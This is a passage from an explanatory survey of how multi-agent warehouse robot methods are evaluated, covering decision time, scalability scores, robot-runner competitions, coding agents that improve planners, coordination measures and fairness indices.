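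Now suppose the simulator needs 10 milliseconds per step, as a detailed physical simulation might. Simulation alone then takes 111 hours for the on-policy method and 11 for the off-policy method. The off-policy method would have to spend at least 90 milliseconds per step on learning to be as slow, so allowing the on-policy method ten times as many steps would probably favour it.

The convention also assumes that the only drawback of running more simulated steps is the time they take. If a single fleet of real robots had to collect the data at one step per second, 4 million steps would take 46 days and 40 million would take 463. Someone collecting data this way should compare the methods after equal numbers of steps. A researcher with a fast simulator may care more about results after equal hours on the same computer. The total of 138,916 hours combines all the methods, so it doesn't show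 how the two kinds compare in running time.

### Decision time

Warehouse operators care about decision time because robots have to stand still while they wait for instructions. Decision time depends on the number of robots, the size of any network the method uses, the hardware, and how far ahead the method looks.

Two methods in the POGEMA comparison, Follower and MATS-LP, show how much looking ahead adds to runtime. In both, each robot acts on its own observations, but MATS-LP also runs a tree search for every robot at every step to simulate what nearby robots might do. On 768 lifelong warehouse episodes with between 32 and 192 robots, Follower took 0.69 hours in total and MATS-LP took 163.68. Follower therefore averaged about 13 milliseconds per time step and MATS-LP about 3 seconds.

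Rule-based planners face the same choice. PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) plans one step at a time. Robots choose their moves in order of priority, and a robot that is in the way inherits the priority of the robot it blocks and tries to move aside. In *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025) extend this to up to five steps, because a robot that has to turn first can't leave its cell in one step. On a grid where turning takes a step, a robot has 2 possible sequences of cells over one step and 136 over five. The planner may also revisit a robot whose move it has already chosen. The researchers limit how often it does this because the runtime could otherwise grow substantially when robots are crowded together.

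Learning and planning can also be combined. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a network proposes the order in which a planner routes the robots, so the decision time has to include both the network and the planner.

Benchmarks can overstate the decision time of independent robots. If 100 robots each have their own computer, they can run their networks simultaneously, but a benchmark usually runs all the networks on one machine. It can also be unclear which computations count as decision time. A contestant in a competition on Flatland, the train simulator, asked what counted towards its limit of five seconds per time step. According to the answer in beibei's thread *5 seconds per timestep*, the limit covers choosing the actions and building the agents' observations, but not executing the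 actions in the simulator.

### The scalability ratio

Skrynnik and colleagues summarise how runtime grows with the number of agents in a single score. They run each method on a warehouse map with different team sizes and compute

scalability = (runtime with n₁ agents / runtime with n₂ agents) / (n₁ / n₂),

where n₂ is the larger team. If doubling the robots doubles the runtime, the score is (1/2) / (1/2) = 1. If doubling the robots quadruples the runtime, it is (1/4) / (1/2) = 0.5. A score above 1 means that the runtime grows more slowly than the team.

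The score depends on which team sizes the experimenter compares. For example, a method whose runtime grows with the square of the number of robots scores 0.5 for a team growing from 32 to 64 robots, but 0.17 for one growing from 32 to 192.

It also leaves out how long the method takes. Consider three methods with these decision times:

| | 32 robots | 192 robots | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 1 |
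| Method B | 2 s | 3 s | 4 |
| Method C | 2 s | 12 s | 1 |

If the robots need instructions every second, method A always produces them on time, and methods B and C never do. Yet C has the same score as A, and B has a much better one because most of its runtime hardly depends on the number of robots.

Something similar may have happened in the POGEMA comparison. MAMBA scaled better than most methods in one-shot pathfinding despite a high initial runtime, and Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that running its large network on a GPU could be the reason. Two other learned methods, DCC and SCRIMP, had identical scalability scores, although they describe DCC as the slowest method. In their table of total times, however, SCRIMP was slower than DCC in the warehouse, taking 16.54 hours to DCC's 11.07. The planner LaCAM took 0.24 hours on the same problems.

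In lifelong pathfinding, the planner RHCR scaled worst, with its runtime rising much faster than the number of robots. MATS-LP scaled better but was the slowest method overall. It averaged 3 seconds per step, which would be too slow for a one-second deadline.

A method whose average decision time is below the limit can still be late on some decisions. A planner that always takes 0.5 seconds has the same average as one that takes 0.1 seconds in 95% of its calls and 8.1 seconds in the rest. To judge whether a method is fast enough, an operator needs to know the limit, the longest decision times, and what the robots do when a decision is late.

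### One second per step

In the League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, late decisions affect the result. The task is lifelong pathfinding on a grid where, as in RWARE, each quarter turn takes a time step. Chan, Chen and colleagues explain in *The League of Robot Runners* that if the planner doesn't finish in time, the simulation moves on to the next time step and all robots wait.

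The usual limit is one second. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk use the same rule, under which the robots lose one step for each additional second and the planner can't save unused time. Suppose a planner takes 0.2 seconds for each of nine decisions and 2.5 seconds for the tenth. Its average is 0.43 seconds, less than half the limit, but the robots lose two steps. They need 12 time steps for 10 steps of movement, so they may complete about a sixth fewer tasks than with a planner that makes the same decisions on time.

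Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, describe the 2023 edition of the competition, which they won. It had ten problems with up to 10,000 robots. Planners had 30 minutes to preprocess each map and ran on a server with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. In the main track, robots lost time when a plan was late. A separate track accepted only planners that always finished within the time limit.

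The winners measured PIBT's planning time at less than 250 milliseconds for 10,000 robots in a mail-sorting centre, and less than 20 milliseconds for 800 robots on a map with only 819 free cells. Their planner started with PIBT's plan and used the remaining time to improve it, repeatedly choosing a group of robots and searching for better paths for them. On the three maps with the most robots, it committed to three steps at a time, which gave it three seconds to compute the next three.

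More computation didn't always help. Without additional rules to spread out the traffic, the improved plans led to lower throughput than PIBT alone on four of the problems. Jiang and colleagues say this happens because a plan that is better for the next 10 or 20 steps can leave the robots in a worse traffic jam afterwards.

The League's 2026 edition, which ended in July, introduced delays by robots as well as planners. According to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*, simulated mechanical and communication problems could prevent robots from carrying out their moves on time.

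### Coding agents and the unused second

Most of the effort in building a planner goes into its code, and AI coding agents can now do much of this work. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex Astra several existing planners to improve for five problems from the 2024 League. The agent changed the code, ran simulations, examined what had gone wrong and tried again. Every candidate had to pass automatic tests, including one for the time limit.

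On the most crowded problem, with 800 robots on 819 cells, the final planner completed 4,253 tasks on average, 35% more than the 3,150 completed by the better of two leading competition entries. On the other four problems, the gain was 7% to 11%. All three planners ran on the same 16 processor cores with a limit of one second per step. The agent had developed its planner on these five problems, which gives the planner some advantage, but Eder and colleagues report that it also works on unseen problems.

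Some of the progress came from keeping the planner within its time limit. The first candidates completed only 54 tasks because their search ran out of time and the robots blocked each other. Later, the agent kept its planner within the limit partly by removing the time spent starting new threads. The agent's search for a planner took 42 hours and cost about $700, but this corresponds to training time. The finished planner is an ordinary program that doesn't call a language model while the robots are moving.

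In *Late Autumn* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues asked coding agents to adapt a general planner to one warehouse. The original planner was allowed one second per call but used only 4.8 milliseconds, because a faulty stopping test made it accept the first plan it found.

The simulated floor is modeled on an existing warehouse. It has 691 free cells, 470 of them in corridors one cell wide, and a single cell connects the two halves of the building. Each of the 100 robots can carry two loads and must stay in place for four steps to pick up or deliver one. The score is the throughput over 400 steps.

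The researchers ran six campaigns with four language models. In some campaigns, every idea had to come from a collection of 137 summaries of papers and competition reports, while in others the agents could use any source. An agent could test its changes on public random seeds, but the official score came from ten hidden ones. It had to submit every working change that affected the planner's behaviour, even if its own tests showed no improvement, so it couldn't hide bad results. Each campaign ended after 100 official evaluations.

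#### Noise and fresh seeds

A planner with a time limit finds better or worse plans depending on how busy the computer is. Competition for the processor alone could change the average score by about 0.025. Six evaluations of the unmodified planner ranged from 1.198 to 1.249 tasks per step. The agents therefore had instructions to treat any difference below 0.03 as noise.

The agents set a new best score 102 times, but only 27 of these improvements exceeded 0.03, and many of the smaller ones may have been luck. The best of 100 noisy scores is also likely to be too high, so Tang and colleagues tested each campaign's best version on 20 new seeds.

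| Model | Source of ideas | Gain, hidden seeds | Gain, fresh seeds | Planner time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Papers | 60% | 63% | 21.2 s |
| Opus 5.5 | Any | 52% | 55% | 189.9 s |
| Fable 5.1 | Papers | 53% | 54% | 11.3 s |
| Fable 5.1 | Any | 43% | 44% | 94.1 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | Papers | 22% | 22% | 2.9 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Papers | 22% | 24% | 342.1 s |

Each of the six versions beat the original planner on all 20 seeds. Their scores were slightly lower than on the hidden seeds, by at most 0.024, but the original planner also scored lower, so the percentage gains are no smaller. The total gains are therefore real, although this test can't confirm each small improvement that led to them.

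In three of the four campaigns with Claude models (Opus and Fable), the models found that a robot that stops in a narrow corridor blocks every robot behind it. They found similar solutions. One rule gives priority to robots leaving a corridor, so robots entering it have to back out. Another makes the planner less likely to send a robot to a place behind an occupied part of a corridor. Together, these rules account for 28% to 67% of the gains in those campaigns.

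#### Other warehouses

Tang and colleagues then tested the six final versions, unchanged, in seven other configurations. Each configuration differed in one respect, such as the layout, the number of robots or the mix of tasks. The versions did significantly better than the original planner in 40 of the 42 combinations of version and configuration.

The Claude and GPT versions of the planner kept 57% to 91% of their gain in tasks per step on a different layout that also had narrow aisles. They kept 64% to 110% with 150 robots but only 25% to 43% with 60, presumably because fewer robots block each other less often. They did worst when 80% of the tasks were outgoing deliveries, instead of half. In that test, the Claude versions gained only 3% to 10%, and both GPT versions completed 6% fewer tasks than the original planner. An operator whose orders change with the season might need a separate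 version for each pattern of demand.

#### Compute and the missed deadline

The gains came partly from better rules and partly from more computation. Among the versions by Claude models, those that relied on papers used 4 to 10 times as much planner time as the original, and those that could use any source used 53 to 91 times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol's version used 112 times as much. These factors are approximate because the original planner's time varied between 1.8 and 3.8 seconds per episode.

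More computation didn't reliably produce a better planner. Sol's version took 30 times as long as Fable's paper-based one and improved the score less than half as much. Most of Sol's increase in runtime came from its last change, which multiplied the planner time by 87 and raised the score by 0.008, well within the noise. The instructions had advised accepting a clearly higher runtime only for a gain of about 0.1 or more.

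All comparisons are with the unmodified planner. If the researchers had also tested a version with its stopping test repaired, so that it could use the full second, they could have separated the effect of the agents' ideas from the effect of the extra computation.

The final versions changed between 700 and 2,400 lines of code, but a typical improvement changed only 27, so the researchers could review the improvements one at a time. In Opus's version with free choice of sources, they found a mistake that hadn't shown up in the score. The planner first tries out possible moves for up to 880 milliseconds, then gives its main search a new one-second limit instead of the remaining 120 milliseconds. A call could therefore take nearly 1.9 seconds.

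The mistake didn't affect the score because the calls in the tests happened to stay within the limit, but it could on a slower or busier computer. Under the League's rule, each call over the limit would make all 100 robots lose a step. Tang and colleagues recommend that future campaigns grade the time per call as well as the throughput. The study also didn't measure how long orders wait, how much energy the robots use or how quickly they wear out, so the agents had no reason to reduce any of these.

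## How agents coordinate

The coding agents in Tang and colleagues' study improved a warehouse planner partly by noticing how robots blocked narrow corridors, which they couldn't have learned from throughput alone. Suppose each of two four-robot teams delivers ten shelves in 500 steps. On one team, all four robots work and often block each other. On the other, three robots keep out of each other's way and the fourth stands in a corner. Both teams have a return of 10, but the first needs better rules for right of way, and the second needs to put its fourth robot to work.

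Process measures count events during a run, such as blocked moves or failed joint actions. Cardei and colleagues sort these measures into four groups and choose different ones for each simulator.

| | STAT (task allocation) | LBF | RWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Assignment conflicts | Failed loads, synchronisation failures | Cancelled moves |
| Joint task completion | Tasks per step | Food collected, in total and per step | Deliveries, in total and per step |
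| Division of labour | Assignment diversity | Balance of participation, variety of partners | Spread of deliveries |
| Efficiency | Forced idling | Synchronisation delay | Steps per delivery, share of idle actions |

To apply the framework elsewhere, a researcher identifies the moments when agents' choices affect each other, counts what happens at those moments, and interprets the counts together with the return. The counts need a suitable denominator, because a team that makes twice as many decisions has twice as many chances to make a bad one. Cardei and colleagues deliberately don't combine the measures into a single coordination score.

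### One round of task allocation

In STAT, agents can interfere with each other only by picking the same task, and when they do, all but the closest lose a time step. A decision round is a step in which at least one free agent picks a task. The number of conflicts in a round is the number of tasks that more than one agent picked. Forced idling is the number of agents that lose a time step to these conflicts, and assignment diversity is the number of different tasks that the team takes on.

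Suppose five agents are free and there are at least five open tasks. If agents A, B and C pick task 1, D picks task 2 and E picks task 3, there is one conflict. If B is closest to task 1, A and C have to idle, and the team takes on three tasks. Other choices give different results:

| Tasks picked by A, B, C, D, E | Conflicts | Forced idling | Assignment diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
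| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The second row has twice as many conflicts as the first but no more wasted time. The third has the same number of conflicts as the first but twice as much wasted time. Forced idling and assignment diversity always add up to the number of free agents, so within a single round either can be calculated from the other.

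Even a perfect team can't always avoid conflicts, because a free agent must pick a task whenever one is open. If two agents are free and only one task is left, both must pick it.

Counting conflicts and counting idle agents give different results for the largest team that Cardei and colleagues tested, with nine agents and 25 tasks. IQL averaged 0.173 conflicts per decision round and MAA2C averaged 0.148, which isn't a significant difference. But IQL averaged 0.615 idle agents per round, against 0.171 for MAA2C. On average, each conflict left about 3.6 agents idle for one step under IQL and about 1.2 under MAA2C. IQL's independent learners apparently tended to crowd onto the same task. All agents in STAT start from the same point, so if all nine picked the same task in the first step, eight would have to idle. If those eight then all picked the same task in the next step, seven would have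 to idle, and so on.

### Similar returns, different conflicts

Cardei and colleagues compared every pair of methods within each of nine STAT configurations, 276 pairs in all. In 121 pairs, the average returns were within 1% of each other. Of these, 38 (31%) differed at least twofold in forced idling, and 31 (26%) differed at least twofold in conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold on at least one measure.

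MAPPO and IPPO have identical results in seven configurations, so not all of these pairs are independent evidence. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) omits MAPPO from its tests on a fully observable cooking game because a centralised critic is redundant there.

In the published averages per decision round, 32 of the 121 similar pairs (26%) differ at least twofold in forced idling. The figure of 38 probably comes from idling per episode or per time step. Counting MAPPO and IPPO as one method wherever their results are identical leaves 98 similar pairs, of which 28 (29%) differ at least twofold, so the duplicates don't explain the result.

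Chance may explain some of the gaps, since each average comes from only five trained teams. In the smallest configuration, for example, the forced idling of DQN, which controls all agents with one network, was 0.093 ± 0.073. Other gaps are too large for chance to explain. With five agents and 100 tasks, MAA2C and IQL had nearly equal returns (6,090 and 6,106), but IQL's agents idled nine times as much (0.154 agents per round against 0.017). They still completed slightly more tasks per step.

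This is possible because a conflict in STAT wastes little time. The team takes on at least one task in every decision round, so 100 tasks need at most 100 rounds, and IQL's agents lose at most about 15 steps in total. An episode lasts roughly 490 steps, or about 2,450 across five agents, so idling takes up at most about 0.6% of their time.

#### Penalising conflicts

Agents might run into conflicts simply because the reward doesn't discourage them. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, using the reward

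r = task reward − λ × (number of agents that lose a conflict),

with λ set to 1 instead of 0. They left the penalty out when they scored the trained teams, so that the returns would be comparable.

The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a version of DQN that splits the joint action into smaller parts), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL. Return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. IQL's conflict rate was still three times as high as FDQN's, so the missing penalty can't be the only reason the methods differ.

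The experiment shows that a designer can reduce conflicts with almost no loss of return. It also confirms that the conflicts had not been hurting these teams' performance much.

### Failed loads in Level-Based Foraging

In LBF, a load event is a time step in which at least one agent next to a food item tries to pick it up. The event is a failed load if the combined level of the agents that try is below the item's level. A failed load is also a synchronisation failure if the agents next to the item could have picked it up had they all tried. The synchronisation delay is the number of steps from when enough agents are in place until the item is picked up.

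Suppose an item has level 3, agent A has level 2 and agent B has level 1. B is already next to the item and tries to pick it up in steps 10, 11 and 12. A arrives at the end of step 12 but does nothing in step 13, while B tries again. In step 14 both try and succeed. Four of the five load events failed, but only the one in step 13 was a synchronisation failure. The delay is two steps.

Cardei and colleagues tested several methods on an 8 × 8 grid where two agents have to pick up both food items together. MAPPO and IQL had almost the same return.

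| | MAPPO | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Failed loads, share of load events | 53.2% | 18.8% |
| Synchronisation failures, share of load events | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Synchronisation delay, steps | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Food collected per step | 0.167 | 0.194 |

IQL's failed-load rate was 65% lower than MAPPO's, but MAPPO's agents didn't necessarily waste that much more time. In the example above, B had to wait for A anyway, and trying to load at every step is a sensible way to wait. Only about 6% of MAPPO's failed loads were synchronisation failures. In the rest, the agents next to the food weren't strong enough to load it, perhaps often because a partner was still on its way.

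More importantly, IQL collected 16% more food per step than MAPPO. Its teams needed about 10 steps to collect both items, while MAPPO's needed about 12. An ordinary step count would also show this difference, but LBF's return doesn't.

A team that collects very little can also have a low failed-load rate or a short synchronisation delay. With three agents that see the whole grid, QMIX had the lowest failed-load rate (21%) and the shortest delay (0.33 steps) of the four methods, but it collected only 0.16 of the three food items per episode. The delay includes only items that the team collects, so food the agents never pick up doesn't increase it.

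### Blocked moves and teams that hardly work

A move in RWARE counts as cancelled if a robot tries to drive forward but stays in the same cell. The cancelled-move rate is the share of attempts to drive forward that are cancelled. Steps per delivery is the episode length divided by the number of deliveries. Cardei and colleagues measure the spread of deliveries across robots with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the robots' delivery counts divided by their mean. It is 0 if all robots deliver equally often. With four robots, its highest possible value is 1.73, which occurs when one robot makes all the deliveries.

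In the small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO looks better on three of these measures and is far worse at the job.

| | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per episode | 0.12 | 2.71 |
| Cancelled-move rate | 0.16% | 2.27% |
| Share of idle actions | 19% | 0% |
| Steps per delivery, as logged | 42.3 | 131.9 |
| Spread of deliveries | 0.15 | 0.28 |

MAPPO's robots rarely blocked each other, but they hardly delivered anything. Their idle actions were probably concentrated in one run. The average of 19% and its very wide confidence interval fit one team that stood still about 95% of the time and four that hardly ever did. Those four would have been active without delivering much. They may have mostly turned on the spot, for example, which would also explain why they rarely blocked each other. MAPPO's much better result in an older benchmark remains unexplained.

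MAPPO's figure of 42.3 steps per delivery is misleading because the software records 0 for an episode without deliveries. Dividing total steps by total deliveries gives about 4,200 for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO. The measure of how evenly deliveries are spread is also misleading, because it counts an episode without deliveries as perfectly even. Cardei and colleagues warn readers to interpret steps per delivery together with the number of deliveries, and they use this warehouse to show that low interference can simply mean the agents did little work.

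#### POGEMA's coordination score

A team can get the best possible coordination score in POGEMA without moving at all. Skrynnik and colleagues define the score as

1 − collisions / (number of agents × episode length).

For 64 agents and 256 steps, the denominator is 16,384. A team with 800 collisions scores 0.95, and a team whose agents never leave their starting cells scores 1.

The coordination score also includes attempts to drive into an obstacle, which have little to do with coordination. The tree-search method MATS-LP never makes such attempts because its software rules them out. Adding the same filter to another method could raise its score even if its agents responded to each other as before.

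Few collisions don't guarantee high throughput. In lifelong pathfinding, ASwitcher and LSwitcher, two methods that alternate between planning and a learned policy, had the fewest collisions on random maps and mazes, but Follower and MATS-LP had higher throughput on these maps. On city maps with 256 agents, ASwitcher and LSwitcher completed 3.80 and 3.67 tasks per step, while Follower and MATS-LP completed 4.81 and 4.69. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute the Switchers' mediocre results partly to starting without a map of the surroundings, so their lower throughput doesn't mean that they were too cautious.

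Dividing collisions by completed tasks instead of agent-steps would remove the advantage of standing still, but a team that completed no tasks would have no score.

### Roles and interdependence

Conflicts and blocked moves show where teamwork fails. Other measures describe how agents divide up roles and how much they rely on each other.

#### Role diversity

*Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) measures the difference between two agents in three ways and averages each result over all pairs in the team.

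The first measure compares what the agents do. It averages each agent's action probabilities over a period and calculates the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the averages p and q,

Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ q ln(q/p).

If one robot moves 80% of the time and waits 20%, and another does the reverse, the result is 1.66. If both behave the same way on average, the result is 0, even if they never do the same thing at the same moment.

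The second measure compares where the agents are, using the overlap between the areas they observe. More overlap means less diversity. The third compares their contributions by dividing the difference between the agents' estimated values by the highest value in the team. Two agents with values of 10 and 6 would have a diversity of 0.4.

These measures are meant to help researchers choose a training method. When agents contribute about equally, Hu and colleagues recommend a method that learns how to combine the agents' values, such as QMIX. When contributions differ enough that diversity exceeds 0.5, they recommend a fixed rule, such as VDN's sum, or independent learning. In a StarCraft battle with four identical units, where diversity was below 0.1, QMIX scored 18.8 and VDN 17.1. With four different units against five enemies, diversity was above 0.5, and VDN scored 15.3 and QMIX 3.6.

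They also recommend giving each agent its own network when the agents' actions differ a lot. This rule fits the results less well. In one task with moving particles and an action diversity of 17.6, separate networks improved the reward by 53.2, compared with 15.9 for a shared network. But in two other particle tasks with slightly higher diversity (17.8 and 18.3), a shared network did slightly better.

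Hu and colleagues tested their measures only on StarCraft and particle tasks. The robots in RWARE all have the same job, so the rule would suggest a shared network. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing a network more than doubled IPPO's return in a four-robot warehouse, which would fit the rule, but they didn't measure role diversity.

#### Helping and being helped

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts how often one agent's action creates a condition that another agent's action needs. It uses Overcooked, a grid game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form an interdependence. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup that helps the team reach its goal, but not if the cooks just pass the onion back and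 forth.

Two agents, one trained with COLE and the other with HSP, each played with a copy of themselves in a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone. Both pairs scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair averaged 1.8, so the COLE pair often worked together while the HSP pair mostly worked separately.

Biswas and colleagues point out that passing onions can be more efficient than working side by side, but fails if the partner doesn't join in. In teams of one human and one agent, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in a kitchen where the cooks had to cooperate, and 0.19 where cooperation was optional. The first correlation partly reflects the kitchen's design, since neither cook can finish a soup there without the other's help.

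The researchers also tried rewarding interdependence directly by adding 0.3 times the number of constructive interdependencies to the training reward. Agents then cooperated more, but the task reward stayed about the same. Conflict penalties had also changed how the agents worked with little effect on the result.

The count would need adjusting for warehouses. RWARE's robots can do their work without handing shelves to each other, so a perfect team could score 0. The adjusted version might instead count how often a robot clears a cell that another robot needs.

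#### Information shared between actions

Tessera and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, to detect coordination without defining in advance what it looks like. Their first measure is how much knowing one agent's action helps predict a second agent's action in the same time step, beyond what both agents' current observations explain. Their second is how much knowing one agent's past helps predict a second agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's past explains.

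The corridor robots illustrate the first measure. Suppose they take turns going first and remember whose turn it is. When they face each other across the corridor, their observations don't show who will enter, but either robot's action is enough to determine the other's, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If robot 1 always goes first, both actions are certain and the mutual information is 0, although the robots coordinate just as well. A low value therefore doesn't prove a lack of coordination, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge.

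The study tested IPPO and MAPPO on 37 tasks, none of them from LBF or RWARE. It found coupling within a time step in 24 tasks and influence over time in 30. A task counted as positive if its value exceeded the average value for randomly shuffled actions. This standard is lenient, because pure noise would exceed its own average about half the time. The study also used the highest value over all agents and training set-ups, which makes a positive result even more likely.

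Agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16 of the 37 tasks. In the others, a high return is weak evidence that the agents have learned to infer what they couldn't see. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports an extreme case in which agents that trained together learned to ignore their observations entirely. Such agents may score well until something changes, such as their partner.

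### Does the process matter if the return is the same?

One could object that the reward is supposed to include everything the designer cares about, so if two teams earn the same return, there is no reason to prefer the one with fewer conflicts. The STAT results give this objection some support. With 100 tasks, IQL's agents idled nine times as much as MAA2C's and still finished as much work.

Conflicts may still matter in ways the simulator leaves out, for example because a real robot uses energy to brake and speed up again, and its parts wear. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet because none of these studies measured energy or wear.

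Conflicts may be harmless in a small team but become a problem in a larger one. The STAT averages allow a rough test. With five agents and 25 tasks on the largest map, no method's return differed significantly from the best. The table orders the methods by how much their agents idled in this setting and also gives their returns with nine agents. IPPO is omitted because its results are identical to MAPPO's.

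| Method | Forced idling per round, 5 agents | Return, 5 agents | Return, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.084 | 872 | 929 |
| FDQN | 0.099 | 858 | 910 |
| MAPPO | 0.107 | 846 | 908 |
| VDN | 0.148 | 867 | 909 |
| QMIX | 0.178 | 856 | 900 |
| QTRAN | 0.256 | 853 | 889 |
| IQL | 0.328 | 854 | 872 |

Ranking the methods from least to most idling at five agents gives almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest return at nine, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation between returns at five and nine agents is only 0.71, so idling would have been a better basis than return for choosing a method for the larger team.

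However, the same calculation for the step from three to five agents, with 12 tasks on a smaller map, gives 0.71 for idling and 0.82 for return. Cardei and colleagues also trained new teams for each size, so these figures describe the methods but don't show what happens when an operator adds robots to an existing team. The evidence for this reply is suggestive at best.

Idling also can't be the main reason IQL fell behind. With nine agents and 25 tasks, its agents together lost at most about 15 steps out of nearly 900. Frequent conflicts may instead be a sign of a problem that wastes more steps, such as agents choosing tasks that are far away.

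The best-supported argument for process measures is that they help find out what is wrong. Hu and colleagues used the agents' contributions to explain why QMIX fails in some battles, and switching to a different method then raised the score considerably. However, their thresholds come from the same tasks they use as evidence, so their rules still need to be tested on new tasks. In three campaigns, Tang and colleagues' coding agents also made much of their progress because they found the blocked corridors.

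Process measures can also rule out an explanation. The table shows how MAPPO's results in STAT changed when Cardei and colleagues varied one factor at a time.

| Change | Return | Tasks per step | Forced idling per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from 25 × 15 to 50 × 30 | 1,291 → 846 | 0.330 → 0.174 | 0.158 → 0.107 |
| 25 tasks to 50 | 846 → 2,701 | 0.174 → 0.191 | 0.107 → 0.061 |
| 5 agents to 9 | 846 → 908 | 0.174 → 0.265 | 0.107 → 0.241 |

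On the larger map, the agents completed about half as many tasks per step but idled less. The longer distances slowed them down, and a better way to avoid conflicts would hardly have helped. With 80% more agents, the team completed only 52% more tasks per step, and forced idling more than doubled. Conflicts contributed little to this, taking up less than 1% of the agents' time. To improve the larger team, it makes sense to look first at how far its agents travel and how many of them have nothing left to do at the end.

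## How work and reward are shared among agents

Suppose two teams of four robots each make 40 deliveries. On team A every robot makes 10, while on team B the robots make 25, 10, 4 and 1. The teams have the same total, average per robot and throughput, so these scores don't show that one of team B's robots does hardly anything. To detect this, a researcher has to record each robot's deliveries and measure how uneven they are.

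### Measuring an unequal split

A common measure is Jain's index. For amounts x₁, …, xₙ it is

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²).

Team A scores 1. Team B scores 40² / (4 × 742), or about 0.54. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) proposed the index for computer networks in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. They wanted a number that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, works for any number of users and responds to every change in the allocation. If k of n users get equal amounts and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n, so Team B's split is about as uneven as one in which two of the four robots share all the work equally. The lowest possible value is 1/n, which is 0.25 for four robots but 0.5 for two.

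The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σ xᵢ).

The differences in deliveries between Team B's six pairs of robots are 15, 21, 24, 6, 9 and 3, which add up to 78. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is G = 156 / 320, or about 0.49. Team A's coefficient is 0. If one of four robots made all the deliveries, it would be 0.75.

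The minimum share is the smallest amount divided by the total. Two other measures also take into account how much the agents receive. One is the product of their returns. The other is the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the amounts from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

F = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ.

The table uses the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and adds a team C whose robots make one delivery each.

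| | Team A (10, 10, 10, 10) | Team B (25, 10, 4, 1) | Team C (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Minimum share | 25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Product | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Generalised Gini welfare | 10 | 6.1 | 1 |

Team C gets perfect scores on the measures of evenness, although none of its robots delivers more than the least active robot on team B. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) distinguish these measures from social welfare functions, which increase both when every agent gets more and when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one. The product and the generalised Gini function are social welfare functions, so they rank team B above team C and team A above both. One drawback of the product is that it is 0 whenever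 any robot delivers nothing, however well the others do.

The coefficient of variation (CV), with which Cardei and colleagues measured the spread of deliveries, is directly related to Jain's index. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, the mean of the squares is m² + s², so

J = m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + CV²).

Team B has a CV of 0.92, which gives 0.54 again. Reporting both Jain's index and the CV of the same amounts is therefore redundant. The formula also lets readers compare papers that use different measures. For example, the CV of 0.28 for IPPO's four warehouse robots corresponds to a Jain's index of about 0.93.

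An index of 0.93 may not indicate any real inequality. If four identical robots are equally likely to make each delivery, Jain's index averages about 0.93 over 40 deliveries by chance alone, and only 0.62 over four. Team B's 0.54 over 40 deliveries is far below what chance would produce, but the same value over four deliveries would not be unusual.

### Choosing what to compare

Jain and colleagues deliberately leave open which amounts their index should compare. In a warehouse, these could be rewards, deliveries, distance travelled, time spent waiting or exposure to collisions, and a split can be even in one respect and uneven in another. If four robots make 10 deliveries each but drive 100, 200, 300 and 400 cells, Jain's index is 1 for deliveries and 0.83 for travel.

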